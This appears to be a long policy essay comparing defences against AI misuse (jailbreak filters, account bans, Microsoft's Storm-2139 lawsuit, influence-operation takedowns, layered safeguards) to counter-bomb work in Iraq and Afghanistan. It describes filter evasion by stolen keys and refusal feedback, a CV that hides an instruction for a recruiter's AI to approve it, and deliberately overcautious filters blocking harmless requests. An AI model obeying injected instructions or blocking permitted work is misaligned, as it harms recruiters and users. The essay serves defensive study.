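Companies pay for jailbreak reports partly because they can't patch a jailbreak they don't know about. Anthropic paid $95,000 in bounties for its first contest. After the Fable 5 episode, it opened a new reporting programme for jailbreaks that enable hacking and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The AI Security Institute also shares the problems it finds. But these reports come from people willing to help, and a criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret.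 The company then has to find the misuse in its own records, which is partly why Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

Companies also have to decide which reports to act on first. Anthropic has drafted a five-level severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak can therefore become less serious even if the model doesn't change. In Anthropic's example, a jailbroken model that found a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before the flaw was public, but would score zero today because every scanner detects it. A simple count of jailbreaks is misleading because it gives a trick of no practical use the same weight as one that gets the model to help across a whole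 field.

### The price of a wider margin

Anthropic also made Fable 5's filters deliberately overcautious. They block many hacking-related requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still has to go further to reach anything dangerous. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Anthropic expected the extra false positives to frustrate users, and it acknowledged in June that many had complained. The system sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so each block disrupts the user less than an outright refusal would.

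Anthropic soon reduced the margin somewhat. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85%, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve harmful purposes. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the change allows many more harmless requests and that dual-use requests still trigger the filter. If the filter separates harmless requests from dangerous ones well, the change helped users far more than attackers. But a smaller margin leaves less room for error, and only later red-teaming can show how much protection was lost.

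Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, still describes safeguards that stop the model from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company kept strong filters on Fable 5.2 in November and offered a less restricted version to organisations it had vetted.

### Decline, stalemate or improvement?

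The AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, which is good evidence against relying on a filter alone. This doesn't show that filters are losing ground to attackers, because the institute also got through the earlier systems, and did so much faster.

Stalemate is a more serious possibility, but on the subjects that companies protect most, the record so far shows improvement. Individual filters do lose value as attackers study them. Anthropic had to replace its old design, which once looked robust but ended up with 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, just as the Pentagon had to keep replacing jammers and detectors. The military, though, bought ever more expensive equipment and still found only about half of the bombs, while Anthropic's replacement was harder to beat and roughly 30 times cheaper to run.

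That record measures how hard it is to get past the filters, not how often people succeed. A bomb that a patrol missed often exploded, so the military could count its failures, but a company may never learn that a jailbreak worked. No public figure for filters corresponds to the found-and-cleared rate for bombs. If enough people are trying, the number of successful attacks could rise even as each one takes longer.

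The record is also short. Anthropic's published results begin in January 2025, and the institute's 40-fold rise is between models released six months apart. In Iraq, too, the jammers for low-power triggers looked like a clear success for about a year, until insurgents switched to stronger transmitters.

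## What would "attack the network" mean for AI misuse?

For an AI company, attacking the network would mean acting against the people who misuse its models and the suppliers they depend on, as well as blocking their prompts. Companies already do much of this by closing accounts, suing people who sell illicit access, and vetting customers who want fewer restrictions. These measures have disrupted particular groups, but there is little evidence that they reduce misuse overall. Most published figures count bans, seized websites or the audiences that banned users reached.

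### Measures against people and supplies

The table matches each measure with the military step it most resembles.

| Measure | Whom or what it affects | Closest military step |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | One user, or one of a user's identities | Arresting a bomb planter |
| Tracing linked accounts | The person or group behind several accounts | Matching fingerprints from different bombs |
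| Publishing threat reports | Other companies, journalists and the public | Telling troops about newly discovered triggers |
| Sharing findings between companies | Users who move from one service to another | Combining intelligence at JIEDDO's fusion centre |
| Lawsuits and website seizures | People who build and sell tools for misuse | Raiding a bomb workshop or a parts supplier |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Customers who want a less restricted model | Taking residents' fingerprints to tell them from insurgents |
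| Screening orders for made-to-order DNA | Physical materials | Restricting fertiliser |

Closing an account is much weaker than an arrest, because the user remains free and can open another account. But closing accounts is also far cheaper and safer, so a company can do it thousands of times.

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and its *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a lawsuit over stolen access, describes how it handles misuse. Classifiers score prompts and answers, and other software tracks how often a customer's traffic looks harmful and how serious the apparent harm is. Employees may then read the flagged exchanges and confirm or correct the classifiers' judgment. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Customers who ignore the warning can lose access, as can those whose abuse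 is severe or recurring.

This process uses information that a single prompt doesn't contain. One question about a toxin could easily come from a student, but 40 refused questions from the same customer in one evening are harder to explain.

### What a blocked attempt is worth

A filter that stops 99.9% of forbidden requests only delays an attacker who can keep trying without consequence. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 attempts, that chance rises to about 95%.

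If the company closes an account after five blocked attempts, an attacker who needs about 1,000 attempts for one success will need about 200 accounts on average. The number of accounts is about 1/(pb), where p is the chance that an attempt gets through and b is the number of blocked attempts the company tolerates. If accounts cost $1 each, a success costs about $200, and if they cost $20 each, it costs about $4,000. Closing accounts makes failed attempts expensive for the attacker, even though each attempt is as likely to get through as before.

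Tracing linked accounts can raise the attacker's costs further. Suppose the attacker buys accounts in batches of ten that share a payment card, and the company counts blocked attempts across the batch. The attacker now loses ten accounts for every five blocked attempts, so one success takes about 2,000 accounts.

The company can't close accounts after the first alarm because the filter sometimes blocks harmless requests. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, about the rate Anthropic reports for its newest design, and a busy customer makes 1,000 harmless requests a month. If the errors are independent, closing accounts after one blocked request would shut out about 39% of such customers each month. Waiting for five blocked requests in a month would reduce that to about 1 in 6,000.

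However, the people most likely to lose their accounts by mistake are those whose legitimate work looks most like misuse. If a virologist's ordinary work sets off the filter 1% of the time, the five-block rule has a 97% chance of closing the account within a month. This is a good reason to have a person review each case before the account is closed.

But software can make many attempts before an employee can review them. Shivam (2026), in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports a case from the security firm CrowdStrike in which nearly 200,000 requests went through in two minutes. At that speed, 1,000 attempts take less than a second, so a company would have to suspend the account automatically and let an employee decide later whether to restore it.

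The attempts are also not independent in practice. An attacker who learns from each refusal will need fewer than 200 accounts, while one whose request is especially hard to disguise may need many more. The alarms are most useful while the attacker is still searching, because if the first success reveals a universal jailbreak, the attacker can use it on the next account without setting them off, or give it to other people.

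### The case against Storm-2139

The fullest public account of a company pursuing such a network is Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139. In July 2024, the head of Microsoft's AI incident response team learned that someone had stolen a customer's access key for an AI image generator and was using it to make sexualised images of celebrities. Microsoft says his team revoked the key, but more stolen keys soon turned up on an anonymous message board.

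An access key is a long random string that a customer's software sends with each request. Anyone who has the key can use the service as if they were the customer. Microsoft found that customers had left keys exposed on a public platform, though it said in the complaint that it didn't know how the group had obtained all of them.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted and supplied it, often at several price levels; and users, who made the pictures. One program gave users a form so they didn't need to write any code. Another passed their requests to Azure with a stolen key added to each, and sent back the results. Microsoft alleges that the software also reported when the filter had refused a prompt, which helped the group work out how to get past it.

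This division of labour resembles that of a bomb-making cell, in which a few skilled people make attacks possible for many unskilled ones. It also gave Microsoft better targets than the users.

Azure labels each image file with the service that made it, and those labels helped investigators establish where many of the images had come from. The group's software could strip the labels, but it also saved copies to a computer in Virginia with the labels still attached. Like a tool mark on a bomb fragment, a label shows where something was made but doesn't identify the person responsible. For that, investigators had websites, code repositories, online aliases and the group's own conversations.

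Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that the judge allowed Microsoft to seize a website the company called instrumental to the scheme. Masada explained in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that the seizure would also let the company gather evidence about who ran the operation and how it made money. Microsoft had also revoked the group's access and strengthened its own filters, so it was defending against the prompts while pursuing the people behind them.

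After the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members of the group speculated about which of them Microsoft was suing. Some people suspected of belonging to it emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. Someone also posted the lawyers' names, personal details and photographs online.

In February, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States, but it withheld their names and dropped its civil claims against one of them to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It was also preparing to refer people to the police in several countries.

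The amended complaint accused the group of computer fraud, racketeering, and copyright and trademark violations. Much of it depends on the stolen keys, so someone who jailbroke a model through their own paid account would probably be harder to sue on these grounds.

### What the lawsuit achieved

The infighting is good evidence that the lawsuit frightened the group and produced new leads, but much weaker evidence that people made fewer abusive images, because Microsoft's accounts don't compare the number of images made before and after the lawsuit. Schneier (2025), in *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the lawsuit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end.

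Few users faced any consequences. The amended complaint lists seven, although Microsoft later put the number at ten. Three of the seven had apparently made nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules. An anonymous tipster told the company's lawyers that one of the group's services had more than 3,500 users. If the true number was a tenth of that, the complaint still covered only about 2% of them.

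Arresting a bomb builder deprives the cell of his skill, but software keeps working after its author is arrested. Microsoft alleges that three of the four named defendants each ran their own version of a program that another person had published, so stopping that person in 2025 would not have removed the copies.

*Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, Microsoft's list of its operations against online crime, mentions no arrests in its entry for Storm-2139, though it does for other groups. In November 2024, for example, Microsoft seized 240 websites from a group that sold kits for stealing passwords, and 15 months later an Egyptian court sentenced its members to two or three years in prison. Criminal punishment is possible, but it depends on where the offenders live and whether the local police will act.

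The trade in stolen access continued after the lawsuit. The security firm Sysdig describes people reselling hijacked AI access through an underground marketplace on two messaging services. In August 2026 another firm, Okta, examined data stolen from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Its *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that the data contained thousands of login sessions that still worked. A thief can use such a session to enter an account without a password. Both firms sell security products and have a commercial reason to stress the danger, but their findings suggest that a misuser who loses one account can find another.

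The best evidence that seizures can reduce a supply comes from an earlier case against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. After Microsoft seized the group's websites in 2023, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60%, by the company's own figures. That figure is more useful than a count of seized websites because it is equivalent to a fall in the number of bombs planted. However, Microsoft doesn't say how long the fall lasted, and the remaining 40% of sign-ups could still supply anyone who needed 200 accounts.

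Google had mixed results against Glupteba, a network of hijacked computers. Google's *A ruling in our legal case against the Glupteba botnet* reports that the judge ordered the Russian defendants and their American lawyer to pay the company's legal fees, but acknowledges that the operators had resumed some activity outside Google's services.

Microsoft has responded to this problem by treating some cases as permanent campaigns. Court arrangements let it quickly take down new websites as a group sets them up. One such arrangement, against a Chinese espionage group, ran from December 2021 to June 2025. The approach follows the same reasoning as TF-714's constant raids in Iraq.

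### Influence operations that needed no jailbreak

Some misuse doesn't involve forbidden requests. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert propaganda campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. It posed as a centre for studying the Indian diaspora and India's relations with the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Its local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of these stories reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

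The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to news and foreign-affairs websites. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write the pitches to editors. They also generated batches of social media comments, which drew little attention.

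This would have been very hard for a filter to stop, since polishing an article about foreign policy is a normal request. OpenAI had to look for patterns across accounts and for signs of what the users did with the text. The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This gave OpenAI's investigators an unusual advantage, whereas troops in Iraq had to raid a house to get documents like these.

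OpenAI checked what the operators told their bosses by investigating the campaigns they described, and found that false stories placed in established media had apparently reached more people than fake social media accounts had. This finding is better evidence than a count of bans because it helps investigators decide which operations matter most. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) likewise says that the operations it describes all used AI-generated content but had very different results. A Russian campaign that the company reported in August 2026 was elaborate but seems to have reached relatively few people. OpenAI uncovered it by tracing some AI-generated social media posts back to the website behind them.

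Audience figures still don't show what the bans achieved. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, so the campaign had run for about 15 months before the announcement. Losing ChatGPT did not take away the operators' invented journalists, their contacts with editors or their ability to write. OpenAI said both operations closely resembled those from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

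Banned operators also come back. In October 2024, OpenAI exposed a Russian operation it calls "Stop News". A year later, *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reported that OpenAI had banned another set of accounts trying to make content for the operation. The operators were also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that using several models was becoming more common among the people the company banned.

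If a banned user moves to another company, total misuse may not change. Companies could limit these moves by telling one another whom they have banned and why. This could be useful against groups like Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that some of the group's members also had stolen access to services from Google and several other AI companies, and each company could have seen only its own part of the operation.

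A published threat report offers some of the same benefit. An editor who reads about the fake journalists can check who is sending in articles, even if no other AI company acts. But the operators can also read the report and learn which of their habits gave them away.

### Vetting customers

A company can also decide in advance who may use its models' most dangerous abilities. Anthropic does this with Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of Fable 5.2. According to the company's announcement, the two share the same underlying model. Fable is generally available, but organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply to use Mythos.

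This arrangement helps the virologist who keeps setting off the filter. Anthropic can be stricter with the public because researchers have another way to get their work done. It also makes a lost account harder to replace, since someone who loses approved access has to pass the vetting again under a new identity.

Vetting is difficult because someone planning misuse will try to look like a researcher. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply and 10 are fronts. If vetting catches nine fronts and wrongly rejects 5% of genuine applicants, about 500 honest organisations are denied access and one front gets in. That front can make thousands of requests with fewer filters, so the company still has to monitor approved customers. Small or unknown organisations may find it hardest to prove they are genuine.

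Criminals have beaten identity checks elsewhere. internetcases' *Computer Crime* (2026) describes an American court ruling against a group that got past them with shell companies and forged government IDs. The group sold digital certificates and kept operating after Microsoft revoked more than 200 of them in October 2025. In May 2026 the court let Microsoft seize the group's domain name. Location checks are even easier to evade. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the Russian propagandists got in with a VPN, a common service that hides a user's location.

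Thieves can also avoid the vetting by stealing a key from a customer who has passed it. The Azure service that Storm-2139 used was open only to customers who met Microsoft's criteria, so the stolen keys came from organisations Microsoft had already approved. A stolen key to a less restricted model would be worth even more. Vetted access depends as much on how well customers guard their keys as on how carefully the company chooses its customers.

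### Wrongful bans and privacy

A mistaken ban does far less harm than a raid on the wrong house, but it can still cut a business off from the software it runs on or interrupt a scientist's work. Azure reduces this risk by letting most customers explain themselves, but this also gives more time to people misusing the service who can invent a plausible story.

Lawsuits can hurt bystanders too. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a judge to let it take over much of the business of No-IP, an internet service provider, without warning the company first. Just over a week later, Microsoft admitted that No-IP had not been involved with the criminals it was pursuing. EFF, a digital-rights group, argued that lawyers have a heightened duty of candour in secret proceedings because nobody is there to challenge what they say. Secrecy keeps suspects from moving the website or destroying evidence, but it also excludes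 the person most likely to notice a mistake.

Tips from inside a network can be equally unreliable. The people who wrote to Microsoft's lawyers had a strong incentive to exaggerate what others had done, and some Iraqi informants may have had one too.

All of these measures require companies to know more about their customers. Microsoft stores Azure prompts and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and its employees may read only what the monitoring system has flagged. Some customers handle medical, legal or other confidential material, so Microsoft lets approved ones turn off the monitoring and storage. That protects their data but leaves investigators with less evidence if somebody steals a customer's access.

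Sharing findings between companies makes the privacy problem worse. If one company wrongly bans a customer, all the others could do the same, and the customer might never learn why. Companies can avoid some of this by sharing descriptions of methods or the addresses of criminal websites instead of customers' conversations, though this information is less useful for recognising the same person under a new name.

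### Open-weight models and orders for DNA

None of these measures works against someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers, because there is no account to close and no company reading the prompts.

In December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed ones by about three months. Unless that gap widened, even perfect enforcement at the leading companies would keep a new ability from determined misusers for only a few months.

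That delay is more valuable in cybersecurity than in biology. Vetted organisations can use the time to find and repair software flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. A few months help defenders less in biology, because nobody can repair human vulnerability to a disease the way a programmer repairs software.

The existence of open-weight models also doesn't mean everyone will use them. The largest ones need expensive hardware and some technical skill. Storm-2139's users could have downloaded free image generators, yet they went to the trouble of using stolen access to a commercial one. Account enforcement can still affect people like them, who want the best or most convenient model.

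Controls on physical materials work just as well whether someone's instructions came from a jailbroken model, an open-weight one or a textbook. A person who wanted to make a dangerous virus, for example, might need to order pieces of its DNA from a manufacturer. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is and why they want it. An expert then reviews any suspicious order before the company makes or ships the DNA.

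The nearest military equivalent, the restriction of fertiliser in Afghanistan, had little visible success. Custom DNA is easier to screen because a company has to know the exact sequence to make it, while a sack of fertiliser looks the same whether a farmer or a bomb maker buys it. Custom DNA also has far fewer buyers than fertiliser, so companies can examine each order more closely.

But a customer refused by one company can try another, as smugglers did when one route closed, so suppliers who don't screen limit how well screening works. A dangerous sequence is also harder to recognise if it doesn't resemble any known threat. And the number of refused orders would be poor evidence of success, because many could come from legitimate researchers with incomplete paperwork.

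Screening DNA also does nothing about hacking, propaganda or abusive images, which need no special materials. An open-weight model and an ordinary computer may be enough for those.

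## Where does the comparison with mined roads fail?

The comparison fails mainly because a bomb stays in one place until somebody finds it or sets it off, while a language model writes a harmful answer only when someone asks for it. Patrols can reduce the number of bombs on a road, but the model can write the same harmful answer again after a filter blocks it. Anyone who gets the answer can copy it, and it usually does no harm until someone acts on it.

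The formula for the number of bombs on a road, x/(qy), therefore has no direct equivalent for answers. The closest equivalent to the stock of bombs is the set of jailbreaks that still work, but using a jailbreak doesn't remove it from the set. And once an answer has reached someone's computer, no later sweep can recover it.

A similar problem arises in *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies a theory of crime prevention to AI agents that misbehave on their own. The theory's basic structure of offender, target and guardian carried over with little change, but its ideas of physical place and time did not.

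### Checking every request

A company can filter every request as it arrives, whereas patrols could search only some roads some of the time. Even if a patrol had a perfect detector, insurgents could mine the road again after the search and before a convoy used it. Filtering each request leaves no such gap, so a perfect filter would stop every harmful answer.

This difference favours the defender and makes failures easier to interpret. A jailbreak that gets past a working filter is a detection failure, whereas a patrol couldn't always tell a missed bomb from a newly planted one. Better detection is therefore more useful to an AI company than it was to a clearance patrol, although only on the company's own service.

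### The cost of an attempt

An insurgent had to carry explosives to a road, bury them and leave without being seen, and troops could kill him while he did it. Someone testing a filter gets a result in seconds and usually risks only the loss of an account. This favours the filter's attacker, who can make far more attempts.

The Afghan records list 80,101 planted bombs over almost nine years. Red-teamers made about 695,000 attempts against one version of Anthropic's filters, more than eight times as many. They found 13 serious vulnerabilities, or about one for every 53,000 attempts. If patrols had missed bombs at that rate, only one or two of the recorded bombs would have exploded. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since many of the red team's attempts were probably near-copies of one another. But a miss rate that would have almost ended the threat on Afghan roads still left the filters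 with 13 serious vulnerabilities, each of which an attacker could have used repeatedly.

### Reuse and time to patch

A bomb explodes once, but a jailbreak keeps working until the company fixes the weakness, and one person can share it with thousands.

If people use a jailbreak 200 times a day and the company patches it after three days, they will have used it 600 times. Patching it after one day would cut the total to 200. Time to patch corresponds to time between sweeps. Patching twice as fast halves the number of uses, much as patrolling twice as often halves the average number of bombs on a road.

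Fast patching matters even more while a jailbreak is spreading. If use starts at 200 a day and doubles daily, there are 1,400 uses in three days and 12,600 in six. But a company with a very fast patching team could still do badly against a secret jailbreak, because people can use it long before anyone reports it. A small group that uses one five times a day for six months gets about 900 uses, more than the 600 from a public jailbreak used 200 times a day for three days.

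Reuse mostly favours the attacker, but it also gives defenders chances to catch him. In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) argue that hackers need to reuse tools and infrastructure to keep their costs down, and that "any repetition by the adversary is a liability" if defenders notice it. A jailbreak that thousands of people share is also likely to reach someone who will report it.

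The company can apply a fix for every user at once. This is a large advantage over the military, which took weeks to work out new jammer settings and send them to units across Iraq, and whose updates protected only the vehicles that received them.

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how much a defender could learn from a single successful attack. They used a language model to write many variations on one example from each of six families of jailbreak. They then retrained an input filter on the variations. The new filter cut the success rate of further attacks from the same families by a factor of more than 240, and that of modified versions of those attacks by a factor of more than 15.

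Both results are impressive, but the gap between them shows how much an attacker can regain by changing the method. The researchers chose the modifications, and nobody designed a new attack after studying the retrained filter. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who knew how the response worked might find ways to exploit it.

The ease of updating also has a drawback. If every customer is behind the same filter, a jailbreak that works for one will probably work for all. Insurgents who found a way past one patrol's equipment could still fail against the next patrol, which might have a dog or a different detector.

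### Rebuilding the road

A company can also retrain the model itself, which is like rebuilding a road so that nobody can bury anything in it. The military had little hope of building such roads. According to War on the Rocks, bombs appeared even under roads coalition engineers had just paved.

Developers can change the model itself, which favours the defender in principle, but present safety training is closer to resurfacing a road than rebuilding it. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers usually add this training after a model has learned most of what it knows. The model can respond to far more kinds of input than the training can cover, so gaps remain. A deeper change would have to remove dangerous abilities while keeping the knowledge that doctors and security engineers need, and the two overlap.

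### When the user is the attacker

A route clearance patrol is on the same side as the convoy behind it, but a jailbreak filter has to screen the user it serves. The victim of a jailbreak may be someone who has never used an AI model.

The company has the advantage of seeing the attacker's account, payment details and earlier requests, though it usually can't see the victim. Insurgents rarely left so much information about themselves at the roadside.

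The defender's incentives also change when the user and the victim are different people. Soldiers suffered from both kinds of error, since false alarms delayed them and missed bombs killed them. An AI company loses customers when it refuses harmless requests, but much of the harm from a missed jailbreak falls on other people. Unless laws, lawsuits or public anger penalize the company for that harm, it has a reason to make its filter too permissive. The closest military parallel is the handover of Afghan roads to Afghan forces, which moved the danger from coalition troops to those forces.

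Prompt injection is much more like a mined road than jailbreaking is. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve it. The instruction stays in the CV until a model reads it, and the victim is the recruiter who uses the model. SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* describes six types of attack that use web content to manipulate visiting agents.

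Someone can remove such a trap from a web page, and an attacker can put it back after the check, so the time since the last sweep matters again. But unlike a bomb, the trap still works after its first victim. David C recommends limiting the damage by restricting what a model can do while it reads untrusted material. For instance, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to use tools that the stranger couldn't. This would be like sending an empty truck down a road ahead of the troops.

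### From an answer to a working weapon

A bomb under a vehicle needs no further work from the person who planted it, but someone who gets dangerous instructions from a model still has to carry them out, and may fail.

The best evidence on this step comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives some idea of what a novice could do with no filter to get past.

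Only four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 intermediate steps, out of 22 tracked. A later pooled analysis of the tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

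The trial can't rule out a sizeable effect on the whole sequence, because so few people finished it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

The models are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. More capable models, or users who are better at questioning them, could change it. The trial is still good evidence that a model's test scores can overstate how much it helps a beginner in a laboratory. It is much weaker evidence about hacking, where a model can write and run the code itself, or about abusive images, where the model's output is itself harmful.

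If the model's instructions take a long time to carry out, the company has time to respond. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a universal jailbreak suddenly defeating a hypothetical company's filter. The company would normally retrain its safeguards every 24 hours and buy jailbreaks on the black market if an amateur could afford them, but these measures fail completely against this jailbreak. The risk still takes three months to rise above the company's limit, because a novice needs a long time to turn the model's help into a weapon. The company therefore stays below the limit if it fixes the problem or restricts the model within one month.

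The three months come from example settings, not from data on real attackers. Clymer and colleagues also say that their argument is hard to make for harms that need only a few requests or happen quickly. But when a harmful project takes a long time, a filter can fail completely for a few weeks without causing a disaster, whereas a missed bomb could do its damage as soon as a convoy drove over it.

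### How many failures are tolerable?

About 46% of the planted bombs recorded in Afghanistan exploded, and the coalition kept using the roads for years. The losses were terrible, but no single bomb could decide the war. Reducing explosions by a third was worthwhile in itself.

A filter meant to prevent a rare catastrophe needs a much lower failure rate than the patrols had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people a year seriously seek a model's help with a weapon that could kill huge numbers of people, and that one in 100 of those who get the help succeeds because of it. If the filter failed to stop 46% of the 1,000, matching the patrols' failure rate, there would be between four and five catastrophes a year on average. If it failed to stop 1%, there would be one every ten years, so a filter could do 46 times better than the patrols and still be far from good enough.

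Rare disasters are also harder to learn from. Trebbi and colleagues could study trends in the war because they had records of 36,681 explosions. A company trying to prevent something that has never happened has to rely on red teams and on models like Clymer and colleagues', whose most important inputs are expert guesses. It can't wait for failures and patch them afterwards. Peng and colleagues say their own method, rapid response, may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause great harm.

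Much AI misuse, such as scams, spam and propaganda, usually causes many smaller harms instead, and a company can learn from the ones it misses. Iraq and Afghanistan are a closer guide to these cases, because steady reductions in harm are valuable and no single failure is decisive.

### When layers fail together

Because no filter is reliable enough alone, companies combine several safeguards. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) shows why this is attractive. If a disaster requires all ten of a system's safeguards to fail, and their failures are independent, ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time leave a risk of one in 10 billion, compared with 1% for a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time.

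That condition is easy to forget. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". For two layers that check the same input and miss attacks with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, ρ is zero and both layers miss 1%. If ρ is 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If ρ is 1, they miss the same 10% and the second layer adds nothing.

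AI safeguards often have more in common with each other than military defences did, since many of them read the same text or depend on the same model. Military defences could also fail together. In southern Afghanistan, pressure-plate bombs with almost no metal defeated both jammers and metal detectors. But ground-penetrating radar, dogs and armour worked on different physical principles, so the same bombs didn't automatically defeat them.

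Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards on two small open-weight models, using 100 harmful requests and an automated attacker that knew which defence it faced. With no safeguard, the attacker succeeded against the main model 74% of the time. A separate guard classifier cut this to 3%. A safeguard that compares the model's responses to slightly altered copies of the prompt cut it only to 65%, and the other five made no measurable difference. A developer who counted seven layers would have been relying on the classifier alone, and a second kind of attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past the classifier 19% of the time.

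The researchers also checked whether different safeguards failed on the same requests. They did, but two separate runs of the attack against the unprotected model overlapped about as much. Much of the overlap occurred because some requests were easier to get answered than others, so the experiment doesn't show that the safeguards share a hidden flaw.

Multiplying the failure rates would mislead a company whatever the reason for the overlap. Where the experiment was precise enough to detect a difference, attacks on the assembled stack succeeded more often than predicted from the separate tests. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with a predicted 60%.

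The models tested are old and weakly protected, so the percentages don't carry over to commercial systems. Anthropic found that its probe and its classifier tended to make different mistakes, whereas one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes recognised ordinary harmful prompts well but blocked none of the attacker's prompts. These findings can both be right if, as Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude, a layer's strength depends on the stack, the attacker and the model. In that case, a company has to attack its whole system to know how strong it is.

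Buying the second layer from another company may not make it independent either. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have found correlated errors between language models from different vendors. A safeguard outside the model is more likely to fail for different reasons. DNA screening, for example, doesn't depend on how a prompt was worded.

### Software flaws and drones

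Williams-King and colleagues compare the search for jailbreaks to the search for unknown flaws in software. This comparison fits better than a mined road in several ways because, like jailbreakers, hackers can easily test attacks, reuse them and share them until someone issues a patch.

They argue that defenders can't win by patching if a new attack takes much less effort than a new defence. Their main example is a class of errors in how programs use memory. Decades of work on securing older programming languages had little success, while some newer languages prevent most of these errors by design. They predicted that attackers would keep beating language models until developers found similarly basic solutions. Attackers still get through, but added defences have worked better than they predicted. On the most heavily protected subjects, filters have since raised the time an expert needs to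 get through from minutes to hours, without any such redesign.

It is also unclear whether a complete redesign is possible. David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to treat ordinary data as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping data and commands separate, but a language model processes both as one stream of text, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Jailbreaks are even harder to prevent by separating the two, because a model that did so perfectly would still have to accept instructions from its user, who in a jailbreak is the attacker.

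In their War on the Rocks article, Tenbusch and Phillips-Levine compare IEDs with drones. A drone can look for a target and approach it from any direction, while a bomb stays where it was planted until a target comes near. They expect attacking the network behind the weapons to achieve less against drones, because China supplies about 90% of the drone market and new pilots are easier to train than bomb makers. Jailbreaks resemble drones in this respect, because a published method takes little skill to use and remains available after its inventor is gone.

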